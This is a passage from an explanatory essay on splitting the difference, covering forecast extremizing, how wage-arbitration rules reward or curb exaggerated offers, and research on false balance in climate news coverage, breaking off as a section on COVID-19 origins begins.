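The usual remedy, called extremizing, is to raise the odds to some power greater than one. A forecast of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, adjusted its averages this way.

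The right extremizing power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence differs. If they all read the same article, extremizing only adds unwarranted confidence, including in any mistake they share. Extremizing leaves an average of exactly 50% unchanged at any power, so it doesn't help when one camp says 90% and the other says 10%.

### Why two political camps are not two guessers

Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. He also wrote that the guesses were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory", which is not true of votes in an election.

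The competitors at Plymouth filled in their own cards, and Galton counted every legible one. In a political dispute, somebody usually decides which positions the public hears, and may choose them because they are far apart. Whoever selects the positions also determines their midpoint. Suppose Galton had seen only two cards, one for 1,074 pounds, near the low end of the guesses, and one for 1,208, in the middle. The true weight lies between them, but their average is 1,141, which is 56 pounds too low.

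Political positions are also coordinated. Millions of people may support a policy because their party adopted it, which makes them no more independent than Ann's friends with their podcast. Two parties may therefore provide little more than two guesses, and each party may have chosen its position in response to the other's, or exaggerated it because it expects to split the difference.

Often the two sides aren't estimating the same thing. Suppose one party wants a minimum wage of $10 an hour and the other wants $20. They might agree about how many jobs the higher wage would eliminate but disagree about whether better pay for everyone else is worth that loss. Then $15 may be a good compromise, but it isn't an estimate of anything, so there are no errors for averaging to cancel.

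They may disagree about the number of jobs too, but that question has an answer, and it would make sense to average the estimates of economists who had worked it out separately, whatever their politics. Some evidence suggests that partisans can learn from each other on questions of fact if no one dominates the conversation. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* (2025) cites studies in which networks that gave everyone the same number of contacts reduced political polarization and bias about climate change and immigration. But the people in such networks have to be trying to get the number right, as the visitors to the cattle show were when they paid sixpence to guess the ox's weight.

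## Wage arbitration: how splitting rewards exaggeration

The visitors who guessed the weight of the ox had no reason to lie, because only an accurate guess could win the prize. People arguing about their own pay do have a reason to lie, and it is strongest when they expect someone to split the difference.

Many places forbid police officers and firefighters to strike. If they and their employer can't agree on pay, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Under conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may set any wage. Critics have long complained that these arbitrators just pick the midpoint between the two sides' last offers.

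Suppose a union would be content with a raise of 6% and the employer would like to pay 4%. If both say so, an arbitrator who splits the difference will award 5%. But if the union asks for 10%, it will get 7%. Each extra point it demands raises the award by half a point, however high the demand already is. The employer can likewise lower the award by offering less, and if it offers nothing, the award falls back to 5%.

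The two sides get the same raise they would have got by being honest, but they are now ten points apart instead of two. Neither wants to concede anything, because if the talks fail, a concession will move the award against it by half the amount conceded. Critics call this the chilling effect of conventional arbitration. If only the union is honest, it does even worse. When it asks for 6% and the employer offers nothing, the award is 3%, which is less than the employer was willing to pay.

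Aikin and Casey call this overcharge, a term from Casey's earlier work with the philosopher David Godden. It can happen in arguments about facts too, as when Hector claims there are twenty-four gods so that Janus will settle on twelve. Godden and Casey were objecting to van Laar and Krabbe's defence of switching openly from argument to negotiation, because they thought the prospect of negotiation would tempt people to overstate their positions and give up on the argument too soon.

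### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Arbitrators have a motive to split the difference, because they need both sides to keep hiring them. In New Jersey in the 1980s, each side in a police or fire dispute received a list of seven arbitrators, struck off three and ranked the rest. An arbitrator who had badly disappointed a union could expect unions to strike them off next time. But Farber and Bazerman (1984) point out in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* that arbitrators also need a reputation for awards that fit the facts.

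Past awards won't necessarily show which motive is stronger. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argued that awards can look like splits when they aren't. Suppose both sides can tell from recent settlements that the arbitrator will probably award about 5%. The union asks for 7% and the employer offers 3%, each leaving itself some room. The arbitrator studies the cost of living and the going rate for similar work, and awards 5%. The award is exactly halfway because the two sides placed their offers around the figure they expected, and the arbitrator would have awarded 5% without seeing either offer.

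Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, had 59 practising arbitrators each decide the same 25 invented wage disputes. They varied the offers independently of the facts so that they could separate the effects of each. In one dispute, a radio company paid its workers $8.44 an hour, similar workers in the town earned $8.31, inflation was 11%, and comparable raises were about 8%. The employer offered a 1.4% raise and the union wanted 13.2%.

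The awards blended what the facts seemed to justify with what the two sides had offered. When the offers were an average distance apart, a little under seven percentage points, the arbitrators gave the facts about 65% of the weight. When the offers were further apart, they relied on the facts more.

This greatly reduces the reward for exaggeration. Bazerman and Farber work out what would happen if the facts justified a 6% raise and the employer offered 5%. If the union asked for 10%, it would get 6.7%. If it asked for 15%, it would get 6.9%, but at 20% it would be back to 6.7%, because the arbitrator would by then be giving so little weight to the offers. An arbitrator who simply split the difference would have awarded 7.5%, 10% and 12.5%. The union's small gain from asking for 15% also depends on the employer standing still. If the employer responded by cutting its offer to 2%, the award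 would be about 6.4%. (Bazerman and Farber give 5.1%, but they seem to have left the offers out of the final sum.)

These disputes were imaginary, and only about a tenth of the arbitrators who received them sent back usable answers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with routine splitting. Farber and Bazerman's later analysis covered 1,522 decisions by 64 arbitrators, and 196 of the awards fell outside the range of the two offers, which splitting the difference could never produce. Such awards would be rarer in real disputes, where offers are seldom so far out of line with the facts.

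The most recent count of real awards comes from the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), which studied 2,547 claims between businesses that its arbitrators decided in 2017. Only 5.5% of the awards were in the midrange, which CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers, gives as 41% to 60% of the amount claimed. If awards had been spread evenly between nothing and the full claim, about 20% would have been in that range.

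The association has an interest in this result, since it sells arbitration and many customers dislike the idea of splitting. The study also compared awards with the amount claimed, not with the midpoint between two offers. If a company claimed $1 million and its opponent admitted owing $400,000, an arbitrator who split the difference would award $700,000, well outside the midrange. So the figure is good evidence that arbitrators don't habitually award half the claim, but weaker evidence about how they treat competing offers.

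Many lawyers still believe that arbitrators split the difference. *Putting the Baby to Rest* argues that arbitrators don't "split the baby", but reports that 70% of respondents in a 2011 study by RAND, a research institute, agreed that they do. This belief alone can lead people to exaggerate their offers, because they choose them according to what they expect the arbitrator to do.

### Making the arbitrator choose

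In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens suggested final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a last offer and the arbitrator must pick one. Suppose the arbitrator thinks a 4% raise is right. An employer's offer of 3% beats a union's demand for 6%, because it is one point off and the union's is two. The union could have won with any demand below 5%, so this time its exaggeration cost it money.

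Farber and Bazerman asked their arbitrators to decide the same disputes under this rule. The arbitrators generally picked the offer nearer to what they thought the facts justified, and they judged the facts much as they did when they could set any wage. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical billing disputes since 2022.

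If both sides knew exactly what raise the arbitrator preferred, their offers would converge, as each tried to be slightly more reasonable than the other. When they are unsure, the offers can stay far apart. Suppose they know only that the arbitrator's preferred raise is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 6%, and the employer offers 2%. If the union asks for 6%, it will win half the time and get 4% on average. If it asks for 5%, it will win 62.5% of the time, but its average raise will fall to 3.875% because it gets less when it wins. If it asks for 7%, it will win only 37.5% of the time, and its average raise will also be 3.875%.

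The union's best demand is therefore 6%, and by the same reasoning the employer's best offer is 2%, so they stay four points apart. Final-offer arbitration limits exaggeration but does not eliminate it, and the limit is looser when the arbitrator is harder to predict. If the arbitrator's possible views follow a bell curve, the best offers are about two and a half standard deviations apart. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) used a curve centred on 500 with a standard deviation of 60, for which the predicted offers are 425 and 575.

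### Which rule leads to more agreements?

Supporters of final-offer arbitration hoped that the risk of losing outright would frighten both sides into settling without an arbitrator. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) tested this by having people bargain over money under different rules. The "fair" awards came from the same distribution under each rule, so the arbitrator was equally unpredictable. The bargainers failed to agree at least as often under final-offer as under conventional arbitration. They agreed far more often when there was no arbitrator and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

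Dickinson noticed a flaw in the design. Bargainers under conventional arbitration had seen 100 examples of what the arbitrator considered fair, but those under final-offer arbitration had seen pairs of past offers and which one won. This may have made the final-offer arbitrator look more predictable and so less frightening. Dickinson gave everyone the same 100 examples and had 48 pairs of students bargain over $2 a round. Disputes were again more common under final-offer arbitration, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for each pair's characteristics and history.

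He suspects that the bargainers were too optimistic. In other experiments he ran, the side that wanted a low number expected, on average, that the arbitrator would favour 466, while the side that wanted a high number expected 524. If both sides think the arbitrator agrees with them, both will find a winner-take-all rule attractive.

The timing of the offers matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) noted that earlier experiments had mostly ended the talks before anyone submitted a final offer. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the two sides exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to talk. In their own experiment, the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was about the same as under conventional arbitration when the two sides could settle after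 the exchange, and 15 percentage points higher when they couldn't.

Final-offer arbitration doesn't reliably produce more agreements, at least in the laboratory. Evidence from real disputes is mixed, according to IZA World of Labor, partly because procedures with the same name often have different rules. But whether the two sides agree is a separate matter from whether they exaggerate. They can make fairly reasonable offers and still fail to agree because each is sure it will win.

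### Why a median is harder to manipulate

A group of three or more people can discourage exaggeration without an arbitrator by using the median of their preferred amounts instead of the mean. Suppose five flatmates are deciding how much each should pay into a monthly food fund, and they prefer $40, $50, $60, $80 and $120. The mean is $70 and the median is $60.

If they use the mean, the flatmate who wants $80 can get it by claiming to want $130. If they use the median, claiming $130 changes nothing, because the middle vote is still $60. She could change the result only by voting for less than $60, which would lower the median and leave her worse off. Neither she nor anyone else can gain by lying about what they want.

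The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this in 1980. He assumed that each person has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. Nobody can then gain by misreporting their favourite if the group uses the median. He also showed that if a rule goes only by people's stated favourites, treats everyone alike and never rewards a lie, it must be a kind of median, possibly with some fixed numbers counted as extra votes. (Galton had already recommended the median to juries and committees in 1907, because an average gives cranks more power the crankier they are.)

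Taking the median doesn't help when there are only two parties, because two votes have no middle one. The usual convention is to take their midpoint, which is the mean. Moulin's extra votes can solve this. Suppose the union and the employer agree in advance to count the average raise in neighbouring towns, 4%, as a third vote. If the union asks for 6% and the employer offers 3%, the median is 4%, and it stays at 4% if the union asks for 10%. But the third vote decides every dispute in which it lies between the two offers, so both sides will care very much about who chooses the towns.

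### What onlookers get to hear

People following a political dispute often hear from only two parties and have no third vote to add. Suppose one party thinks a city needs 2,000 new homes a year and the other thinks it needs 1,000. A voter who always splits the difference will settle on 1,500. If the first party knows this, it can ask for 3,000 next year. The voter will then settle on 2,000, the number that party wanted all along, and feel just as fair-minded as before.

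If enough listeners are known to split the difference because, like Janus, they think people exaggerate, they encourage exaggeration by rewarding it. Janus might reply that this does no harm if both sides exaggerate equally, because the midpoint won't move, but some people risk less by exaggerating than others. An engineer who publishes her calculations can't double her estimate of the housing shortage without her colleagues noticing, while a lobbyist might lose nothing by doubling his, which would move the midpoint towards him.

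The arbitration studies don't show how often politicians exaggerate for this reason. Politicians also take extreme positions to please their supporters, and avoid such positions for fear of looking foolish. But a voter can, like the arbitrators in Bazerman and Farber's study, give less weight to the parties' numbers when those numbers are far apart. The voter then needs information from another source, such as the number of families on the city's waiting list. Even a rough idea of the shortage would let the voter judge which party's number is closer to it, and a party that expects this has less to gain by demanding 3,000 homes when it wants 2,000.

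## Climate change in the news: what equal room for both sides does to audiences

In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a philosopher and Green Party campaigner, to debate "Is climate change real?" His opponent would be Philip Foster, a climate change denier who was campaigning to repeal Britain's Climate Change Act. Read refused, and wrote in the *Guardian* that the science was as settled as the "debate" about whether smoking causes cancer, and that the BBC should be ashamed of its idea of balance. The station went ahead with Chris Smith, a virologist and science podcaster, in his place.

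The usual estimate is that about 97% of climate scientists at the time agreed that people were warming the planet. Listeners in Cambridgeshire heard two men who were not climate scientists, one on each side.

The voter who split the difference over new homes went wrong because a party exaggerated. Foster and Smith could both say exactly what they believed and still leave the audience with a false picture of the evidence, because the station had chosen the question and given each answer one guest.

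### Why newsrooms adopted balance

Journalists learned to balance stories by covering politics, where the habit makes sense. The political scientist Robert Entman described the rule in 1989 as giving roughly equal attention to "legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides" in any significant dispute. A reporter covering an election can find the legitimate spokespersons on the ballot, but a reporter covering a dispute about climate change has to work out who they are, which takes time and some knowledge of the science.

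Many reporters have little time to find out which side of a dispute is right. Rietdijk and Archer (2021), in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, cite the journalist Nick Davies on the BBC's online newsroom in 2005. Within five minutes of a breaking story, staff had to publish a one-line version, write four paragraphs for the website and the BBC's teletext service, and do the checking. Five minutes may be enough to confirm what a scientist and a campaigner said, but not to find out which of them is right. By quoting both, the reporter can still publish something accurate.

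Balance also protects reporters from complaints. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called it a "strategic ritual" in 1972, because a reporter accused of bias can point to the quotations from both sides. Fear of complaints may lead reporters to rely on balance even when they have good information. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals, and the BBC's fact-checkers concluded online that they weren't. Yet Hughes, Morani and colleagues (2023) found that the BBC's television news simply set Boris Johnson's claim against a rebuttal from Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader. Lack of time can't explain this, because the BBC had already checked the claim.

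Other motives include the belief that a dispute attracts an audience and the more respectable wish to let people hear the arguments and decide for themselves.

Rietdijk and Archer point out that false balance can occur even when the dissenter is a real expert. The meteorologist Lennart Bengtsson, for example, questions the models behind the United Nations' climate reports, and a reporter who quotes him misleads readers only by leaving out how few of his colleagues agree. In other cases, an outlet presents a non-expert as an expert. In 2020, the *Sun* had "two experts" debate when Britain should end its coronavirus lockdown. They were a professor of international public health and the journalist Toby Young.

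An interview can create false balance even with a single guest. In 2014, the American television presenter Alex Witt interviewed a reporter about a government study of climate change. Witt responded that a quarter of Americans were sceptical and that the Northeast had just had a terrible winter. She may only have been asking why people doubted the science. But if she meant these facts to count against the study, she was mistaken, because neither public opinion nor one cold winter is much evidence about the long-term trend.

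### How common false balance is

The most famous count of this coverage is *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They took a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sorted the 340 relevant ones by how much attention each gave to the view that people were contributing to global warming and to the view that natural changes could explain it all. About 53% gave the two views roughly equal attention, 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it.

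Those balanced articles were not all equally misleading, because giving sceptics half the space was much easier to defend in 1989 than in 2002. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for the United Nations, still thought it would take a decade or more to detect the human effect on the climate clearly. By 2001, it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years.

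Maxwell Boykoff later found that about 70% of American television news segments on climate change from 1995 to 2004 balanced the two sides. But when he looked again at American newspapers, from 2003 to 2006, he found that the gap between their coverage and the scientific consensus had largely closed by 2006.

The 2004 figure is therefore out of date as a description of today's press. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), including Boykoff, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers and other print sources from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They judged that 90% represented the human contribution to climate change accurately, and accuracy improved over time. The remaining 10% included articles that dismissed the science as well as any that were falsely balanced. Some conservative papers were significantly less accurate than the rest,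 including Canada's *National Post*, Britain's *Daily Mail* and Australia's *Daily Telegraph*.

Counting people instead of articles can make the problem look worse. Rietdijk and Archer cite a 2013 study by Media Matters, a liberal American watchdog, which found that doubters made up 18% of the people interviewed about climate change in major American newspapers, but only 3% of climate scientists. They also cite a 2019 comparison of 386 prominent contrarians with 386 prominent climate scientists, in which the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles. That figure covers all kinds of websites, including ones that exist to attack climate science. In mainstream outlets alone, the contrarians' lead was about 1%, but roughly equal coverage still gave them much more than their share of the field.

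More recent work suggests that the debate has shifted from whether people are warming the planet to how soon to act. Painter and colleagues (2023) studied how 20 television channels in five countries covered the IPCC's report of August 2021. Doubts about whether people are warming the planet appeared mainly on some right-wing channels, but arguments for delaying action, such as that it would cost too much or that other countries pollute more, appeared on mainstream channels too. These arguments are harder to classify as true or false because they mix claims about costs with judgments about who should bear them, and reasonable people disagree about those judgments.

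None of these studies can show what readers believed afterwards. An article can give a sceptic half its quotations while making clear that he is nearly alone in his view, and a coder who measures only how much attention each side gets may record the article as balanced.

### What balanced stories do to their readers

Researchers have tested what readers conclude by giving different people different versions of a story. In an early experiment by Corbett and Durfee (2004), people were less certain that global warming existed if their article included scientific controversy about a finding than if it put the finding in its wider scientific context.

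In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke published a similar experiment on the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned American undergraduates to read an article that argued for the link, one that argued against it, one that balanced the two, or one about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less sure that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that scientists were divided. In a companion paper based on 320 students, readers of the balanced article also said they were less likely to vaccinate their future children.

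In Rietdijk and Archer's account of the first result, the balanced article left readers less certain than *any* of the others did, including the one that argued only for a link. This is surprising, if it is right. Perhaps students recognised the one-sided article as one-sided and discounted it, while the balanced one looked like a fair summary. The students read only one article each and mostly had no children to vaccinate, so their answers don't show what parents do years later.

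In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether telling readers how many experts are on each side solves the problem. As he describes in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), he showed every participant a full count of opinions on several issues from a panel of economists convened by the University of Chicago. On whether a carbon tax would be an efficient way to cut emissions, 93 experts agreed, 5 were uncertain and 2 disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 agreed, 27 were uncertain and 36 disagreed.

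Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, which for the carbon tax meant one of the 93 and one of the 2. Everyone then rated how much the experts agreed. Those who had read the comments distinguished less between the carbon tax and the minimum wage, although they saw the same numbers as everyone else. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy on the carbon tax and on other issues where most of the panel agreed. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Koehler found much the same with critics' opinions of films.

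Koehler asked readers how far the experts agreed, and they already had the complete answer. A good argument against the carbon tax could reasonably change their minds about the tax, but it doesn't change how many experts oppose it. So these readers seem to have made a plain mistake, and Koehler suggests three possible reasons for it. They may have pictured the dispute as one person against another and let that affect their idea of the whole panel. They may have found it hard to discount a plausible argument, even from someone they knew to be in a tiny minority. Or seeing conflict may have made them feel unsure.

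The experiment can't separate these explanations. The comparison group read no comments, so we also can't tell whether two comments from the majority would have made the balance of opinion a little less clear to readers too. Participants answered right after reading, whereas someone who hears a radio debate may remember a week later only that a debate took place.

### Whether a reminder of the consensus helps

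In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2022) presented people with the scientific view of climate change and a contrarian view as though the two were equally valid. This lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Emphasising the broad consensus among experts reduced the weight participants gave to the deniers, according to Northwestern (2022), Rapp's university. Researchers call this kind of reminder a weight-of-evidence statement.

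This result and Koehler's can both be true because the two studies make different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp compared balanced stories with and without a reminder, and found that the reminder helped. Koehler compared a full count plus two opposing comments to the count alone, and found that the comments still did damage. A reminder may therefore repair only some of the harm. Editors who have already decided to run the debate should add the reminder, but those still deciding shouldn't count on it to undo all the harm.

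Another idea is to make the panel reflect the balance of expert opinion. In 2014, the comedian John Oliver mocked television debates about climate change by bringing 97 people in lab coats on stage to shout down 3 sceptics. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested a more practical version. In three experiments, 887 people reported their attitudes to vaccination before and after watching a televised discussion between defenders and deniers of its value. They found no evidence that having more defenders than deniers on the panel protected the audience. Warning viewers beforehand about the false-balance effect did help, whether or not the defenders rebutted the deniers' arguments.

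Outnumbering may have failed partly because viewers paid more attention to the arguments than to the number of people making them. Two against one also looks much closer than 97 against 3. The researchers caution that the warning may not work for everybody, since they tested it on highly educated people such as university students. A broadcaster might also find it awkward to warn viewers that the programme they are about to watch will mislead them.

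How much this matters depends on whether people's perception of the scientific consensus affects their views on climate change. A well-known experiment with 1,104 Americans suggested that it does. People who were told about the consensus raised their estimates of it, and those who did also tended to become surer that climate change is happening, more worried about it and more supportive of public action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalysed the experiment, disputed what it showed, and listed other studies in which messages about the consensus didn't change beliefs or support for policies.

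A meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), which pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, falls between these positions. Messages about a scientific consensus raised people's estimates of that consensus by about half a standard deviation, but changed their beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. If false balance works the same way in reverse, a balanced article may greatly reduce how much agreement readers think there is among scientists, but have much less effect on what readers themselves believe. Most of the experiments above measured perceived agreement, so it would be easy to exaggerate the effect on readers' own beliefs.

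### How a careful listener can be misled

Koehler's readers had the numbers they needed but misjudged them. Most people who hear a debate on the radio don't have such numbers, and some philosophers think these listeners can be misled without making any mistake.

Neil Levy argued for a version of this in 2019, in a paper about whether universities should refuse to host certain speakers. An invitation from a respected institution is evidence that the speaker is worth hearing. This is higher-order evidence, like Aisha's altitude, and it is very hard to rebut, because showing that the speaker's arguments are bad doesn't change the fact that the university invited him. Levy concludes that institutions have a reason not to give a platform to unreasonable minority views on matters of great public interest, though he allows that other reasons may outweigh it.

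Terzian applies this to the press, and uses the Cambridgeshire debate as her main example. A staged debate gives listeners evidence about the guests, as Levy's invitation does, and further evidence about the dispute between them. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A respected broadcaster normally puts people on air only if they have something credible to say.
2. So when it invites someone to deny climate change, the invitation is evidence that he and his view are credible.
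3. When two credible people disagree about a matter of fact, the likeliest explanation is that the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. So the debate is evidence that scientists' findings on climate change are inconclusive.
5. Most listeners can't assess those findings themselves, and they learn what experts think mainly from broadcasters like this one.
6. So it is reasonable for them to become less sure that climate change is real.

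The listener doubts a claim because people dispute it, which Aikin and Casey would call bothsiderism. Terzian accepts the label but thinks committing the fallacy is sometimes the rational thing to do.

How much a broadcast debate should lower a listener's confidence depends on the broadcaster's reputation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener is 80% confident that climate change is settled. She thinks the station holds debates on 60% of the open questions it covers but only 5% of the settled ones. Out of 1,000 questions like this one, 800 would be settled, and the station would debate 40 of them. It would also debate 120 of the 200 open ones. Only 40 of the 160 debated questions would be settled, so hearing the debate should lower her confidence from 80% to 25%. If she thought the station debated 60% of both settled and open questions, her confidence should stay at 80%.

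A careful broadcaster therefore does more harm than a careless one when it stages a debate like this, because its audience has learned to trust its choices. If it stages many, the audience may lose that trust and then learn less from it when a question really is open.

Terzian imagines a listener called Pat, who thinks both guests seemed reasonable and decides to "wait and see what's what". That may be sensible, but he also thinks there is probably some truth in what each guest said, which the argument doesn't support. Janus made the same mistake when he settled on six gods. A middle position here might be that people have caused about half of the warming. The IPCC's best estimate is that they have caused essentially all of it, and nothing in the debate would have given Pat a reason to prefer half.

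The argument depends most on steps 1 and 5, and both are weaker than they look. By 2018, a British listener had probably heard hundreds of reports that took climate change for granted, many of them from the BBC. Those reports are also evidence about expert opinion, and one morning's debate on local radio shouldn't outweigh them. The argument works better for subjects a listener has never come across, such as the safety of a new vaccine, and for audiences that use only one news source.

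Misleading evidence also can't be the whole explanation of the experiments. Koehler told his participants exactly how many experts were on each side, so the conflicting comments gave them no new evidence about how divided the panel was, but their impressions still changed. If false balance worked only by supplying misleading evidence, printing the full count beside a story would fix the problem. The harm seems to come partly from misleading evidence and partly from an ordinary failure to use good evidence.

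### Who is to blame

A sceptic might say that nobody forced Pat to draw his conclusion and that he could have looked up the guests' credentials. Terzian answers by considering what a broadcaster implies.

She relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes saying no more than the conversation needs. If someone says more than seems necessary, we look for a reason. For example, a network might report that one guest says climate change is real and another says it isn't. They can't both be right, so listeners look for a reason the network reported both. One listener, Pat, supposes the network thinks both guests have a worthwhile contribution to make. Another, Qat, supposes it thinks experts are divided.

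The network may have meant neither. The philosopher Mona Simion points out that a report of what somebody said can be news because of what it reveals about the speaker, as when a president denies an obvious fact. The network might have broadcast Foster's views for that reason, assuming that everyone already knew the facts and would see how badly he misjudged them. In that case, Pat and Qat have drawn what Terzian, borrowing a term from Jennifer Saul, calls an "audience-implicature", a conclusion that they reasonably think the speaker intended but that the speaker didn't intend.

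The BBC probably didn't set out to deceive anyone. But Terzian doesn't think it can call the result an accident, because it could easily have foreseen how people would take a debate on whether climate change is real, and it could have chosen another question. She concludes that the BBC was reckless if it noticed the risk and negligent if it didn't. She thinks not noticing would be no excuse, since critics had been complaining for years.

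This seems right about the BBC, though it would be harsh on a reporter with five minutes to file. The appeal to Grice is less convincing than the rest. Reporting both sides of a dispute isn't obviously saying too much, since the audience may want to know that the dispute exists. But the verdict doesn't depend on Grice. If experiments have repeatedly shown that balanced stories mislead people, an editor can foresee that the next one will too, whatever the mechanism.

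Some of the responsibility lies elsewhere. Terzian allows that listeners are sometimes at fault, and Foster is responsible for what he said. Read's part is more debatable. His refusal drew national attention to the framing, which may have done more good than winning the argument on local radio would have. But the broadcast went ahead, and listeners in Cambridgeshire still heard one guest on each side.

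### What editors can do instead

The easiest remedy is to ask a better question. Terzian suggests that the station could have asked whether the goals of the Paris climate agreement were realistic, or which measures governments should take first. Read and an opponent could have disagreed just as fiercely about either, without giving the audience reason to think that climate change itself was in doubt. Read said that much of the eventual programme "wasn't bad" but that the framing was awful.

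When reporters do have to cover a dispute about the facts, the rule that they should report opposing hypotheses without favouring any conflicts with the rule that they should favour the most reliable. As a compromise, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposed in *How to Balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2020) that reporters present opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each. A hypothesis with hardly any support may still appear in the story, provided readers can see how little it has.

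Gerken's rule doesn't split the difference, because it doesn't give the weaker hypothesis an equal share. It is hard for reporters to follow, since they must know how strong the evidence is and explain it in a few sentences. Koehler's results suggest that even a perfect explanation might leave some readers with the wrong impression if a vivid quotation from the dissenter follows it.

Rietdijk and Archer think that rules alone won't be enough and that journalists, as gatekeepers who decide what reaches the public, need the virtues of wisdom, vigilance, courage, care and justice. They also claim that the familiar advice to avoid prejudice and dishonesty can make false balance more likely, because a reporter who is anxious about her own bias may add an opposing voice to reassure herself, whether or not the evidence calls for one. Courage might well have helped the BBC's television news with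 the 40 hospitals, but it is harder to see how it would help someone who has no time to read the research.

The BBC's experience shows that a written rule can achieve little by itself. Its editorial guidelines require "due impartiality" and "due weight", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, so they have never required equal time for every view. In early 2016, Koehler cited the BBC as an organisation that reported the weight of evidence. But in April 2018, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom found that Radio 4's *Today* programme had broken accuracy rules by failing to challenge false climate claims from Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor. The Cambridgeshire debate aired a few months later.

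That September, the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, sent staff a much more specific briefing. She told them they didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change for the sake of impartiality, any more than they needed someone to dispute the score of a football match after the referee had blown the whistle. Sceptics could still be included in discussions of how fast the climate will change or what to do about it.

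It is harder to say what makes weight "due". In 2022, David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, said that even people who believe the Earth is flat should expect the BBC to represent their views appropriately. Terzian calls this a surreal extreme of balance, which is a little unfair, since Jordan also said that flat-earthers wouldn't get as much space as everyone else. But he added that the BBC would have to address the idea more if a lot of people came to believe it. That would be a fair reason to report on the believers, and perhaps to explain why they are wrong, but not to present the shape of the Earth as an open question, because more believers wouldn't mean more evidence.

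In 2026, the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States added an instruction to "avoid false equivalence" to the section of its code of ethics on seeking the truth (The Media Integrity Project, *False Equivalence*, 2026). The same passage tells journalists to challenge provable falsehoods instead of repeating them uncritically. The previous version, from 2014, told reporters to provide context and to support the open exchange of views, "even views they find repugnant" (available online as Society of Professional Journalists, *Code*, 2024).

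The society has adopted the revision. Its press release, published in Editor & Publisher as *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*, states that the board endorsed the changes on 25 September 2026 and that 93% of the members who voted at the national convention in early October approved them. The code remains voluntary. The SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) describes it as guidance that does not determine who counts as a journalist.

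The parts of the code that The Media Integrity Project quotes don't define false equivalence, but the committee explains the aim in its notes. It criticises "he said, she said" journalism, in which reporters barely try to assess competing claims even when they could find out the truth. That last condition is sensible, because a reporter who can't find out which side is right does nothing wrong by saying so.

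The revision also strengthens another rule, so that journalists must now give everyone they cover a fair opportunity to respond to criticism or allegations, without exception. The two rules are compatible, though they could seem to conflict. If an inspector reports a safety violation at a restaurant, the reporter should give the owner a chance to deny it and then tell readers what the records show.

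(The society reached its new wording by a good deal of bargaining. "Everybody has to be meeting in the middle," its then president, Chris Vaccaro, told CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) while members were still discussing the draft. He was right, because a committee that has to agree on a text needs a settlement.)

All these rules assume that journalists control what the public hears, and they control less of it every year. Tom Rosenstiel, who advised the committee, told CJR that the press is now less a gatekeeper than "an annotator over what people have heard elsewhere". A newsroom that declines to interview a climate change denier no longer prevents anyone with a phone from hearing his views. But it still decides whether to lend him its reputation, which was Levy's concern, and it can explain what is wrong with claims its audience has already heard.

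The rules also depend on editors judging correctly which questions the evidence has settled, and editors will sometimes be wrong. Dan Axelrod, who chaired the society's ethics committee, wants journalists to work out which side is telling the truth, and to be humble enough to say so when they have made a mistake or the facts have changed.

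## The origin of COVID-19: the cost of dropping a side too early

For three and a half months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped because investigators were still trying to find out where the virus came from. Many scientists, journalists and officials had treated that open question as settled, which was the opposite mistake to the one the radio station in Cambridgeshire made.

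People also confused the question of whether somebody engineered the virus with the question of how the first person caught it. A natural virus can still reach people through research, if a scientist catches it while collecting samples from bats or working with them in a laboratory. Good evidence against engineering therefore does little to rule out a research accident.

### How the question closed

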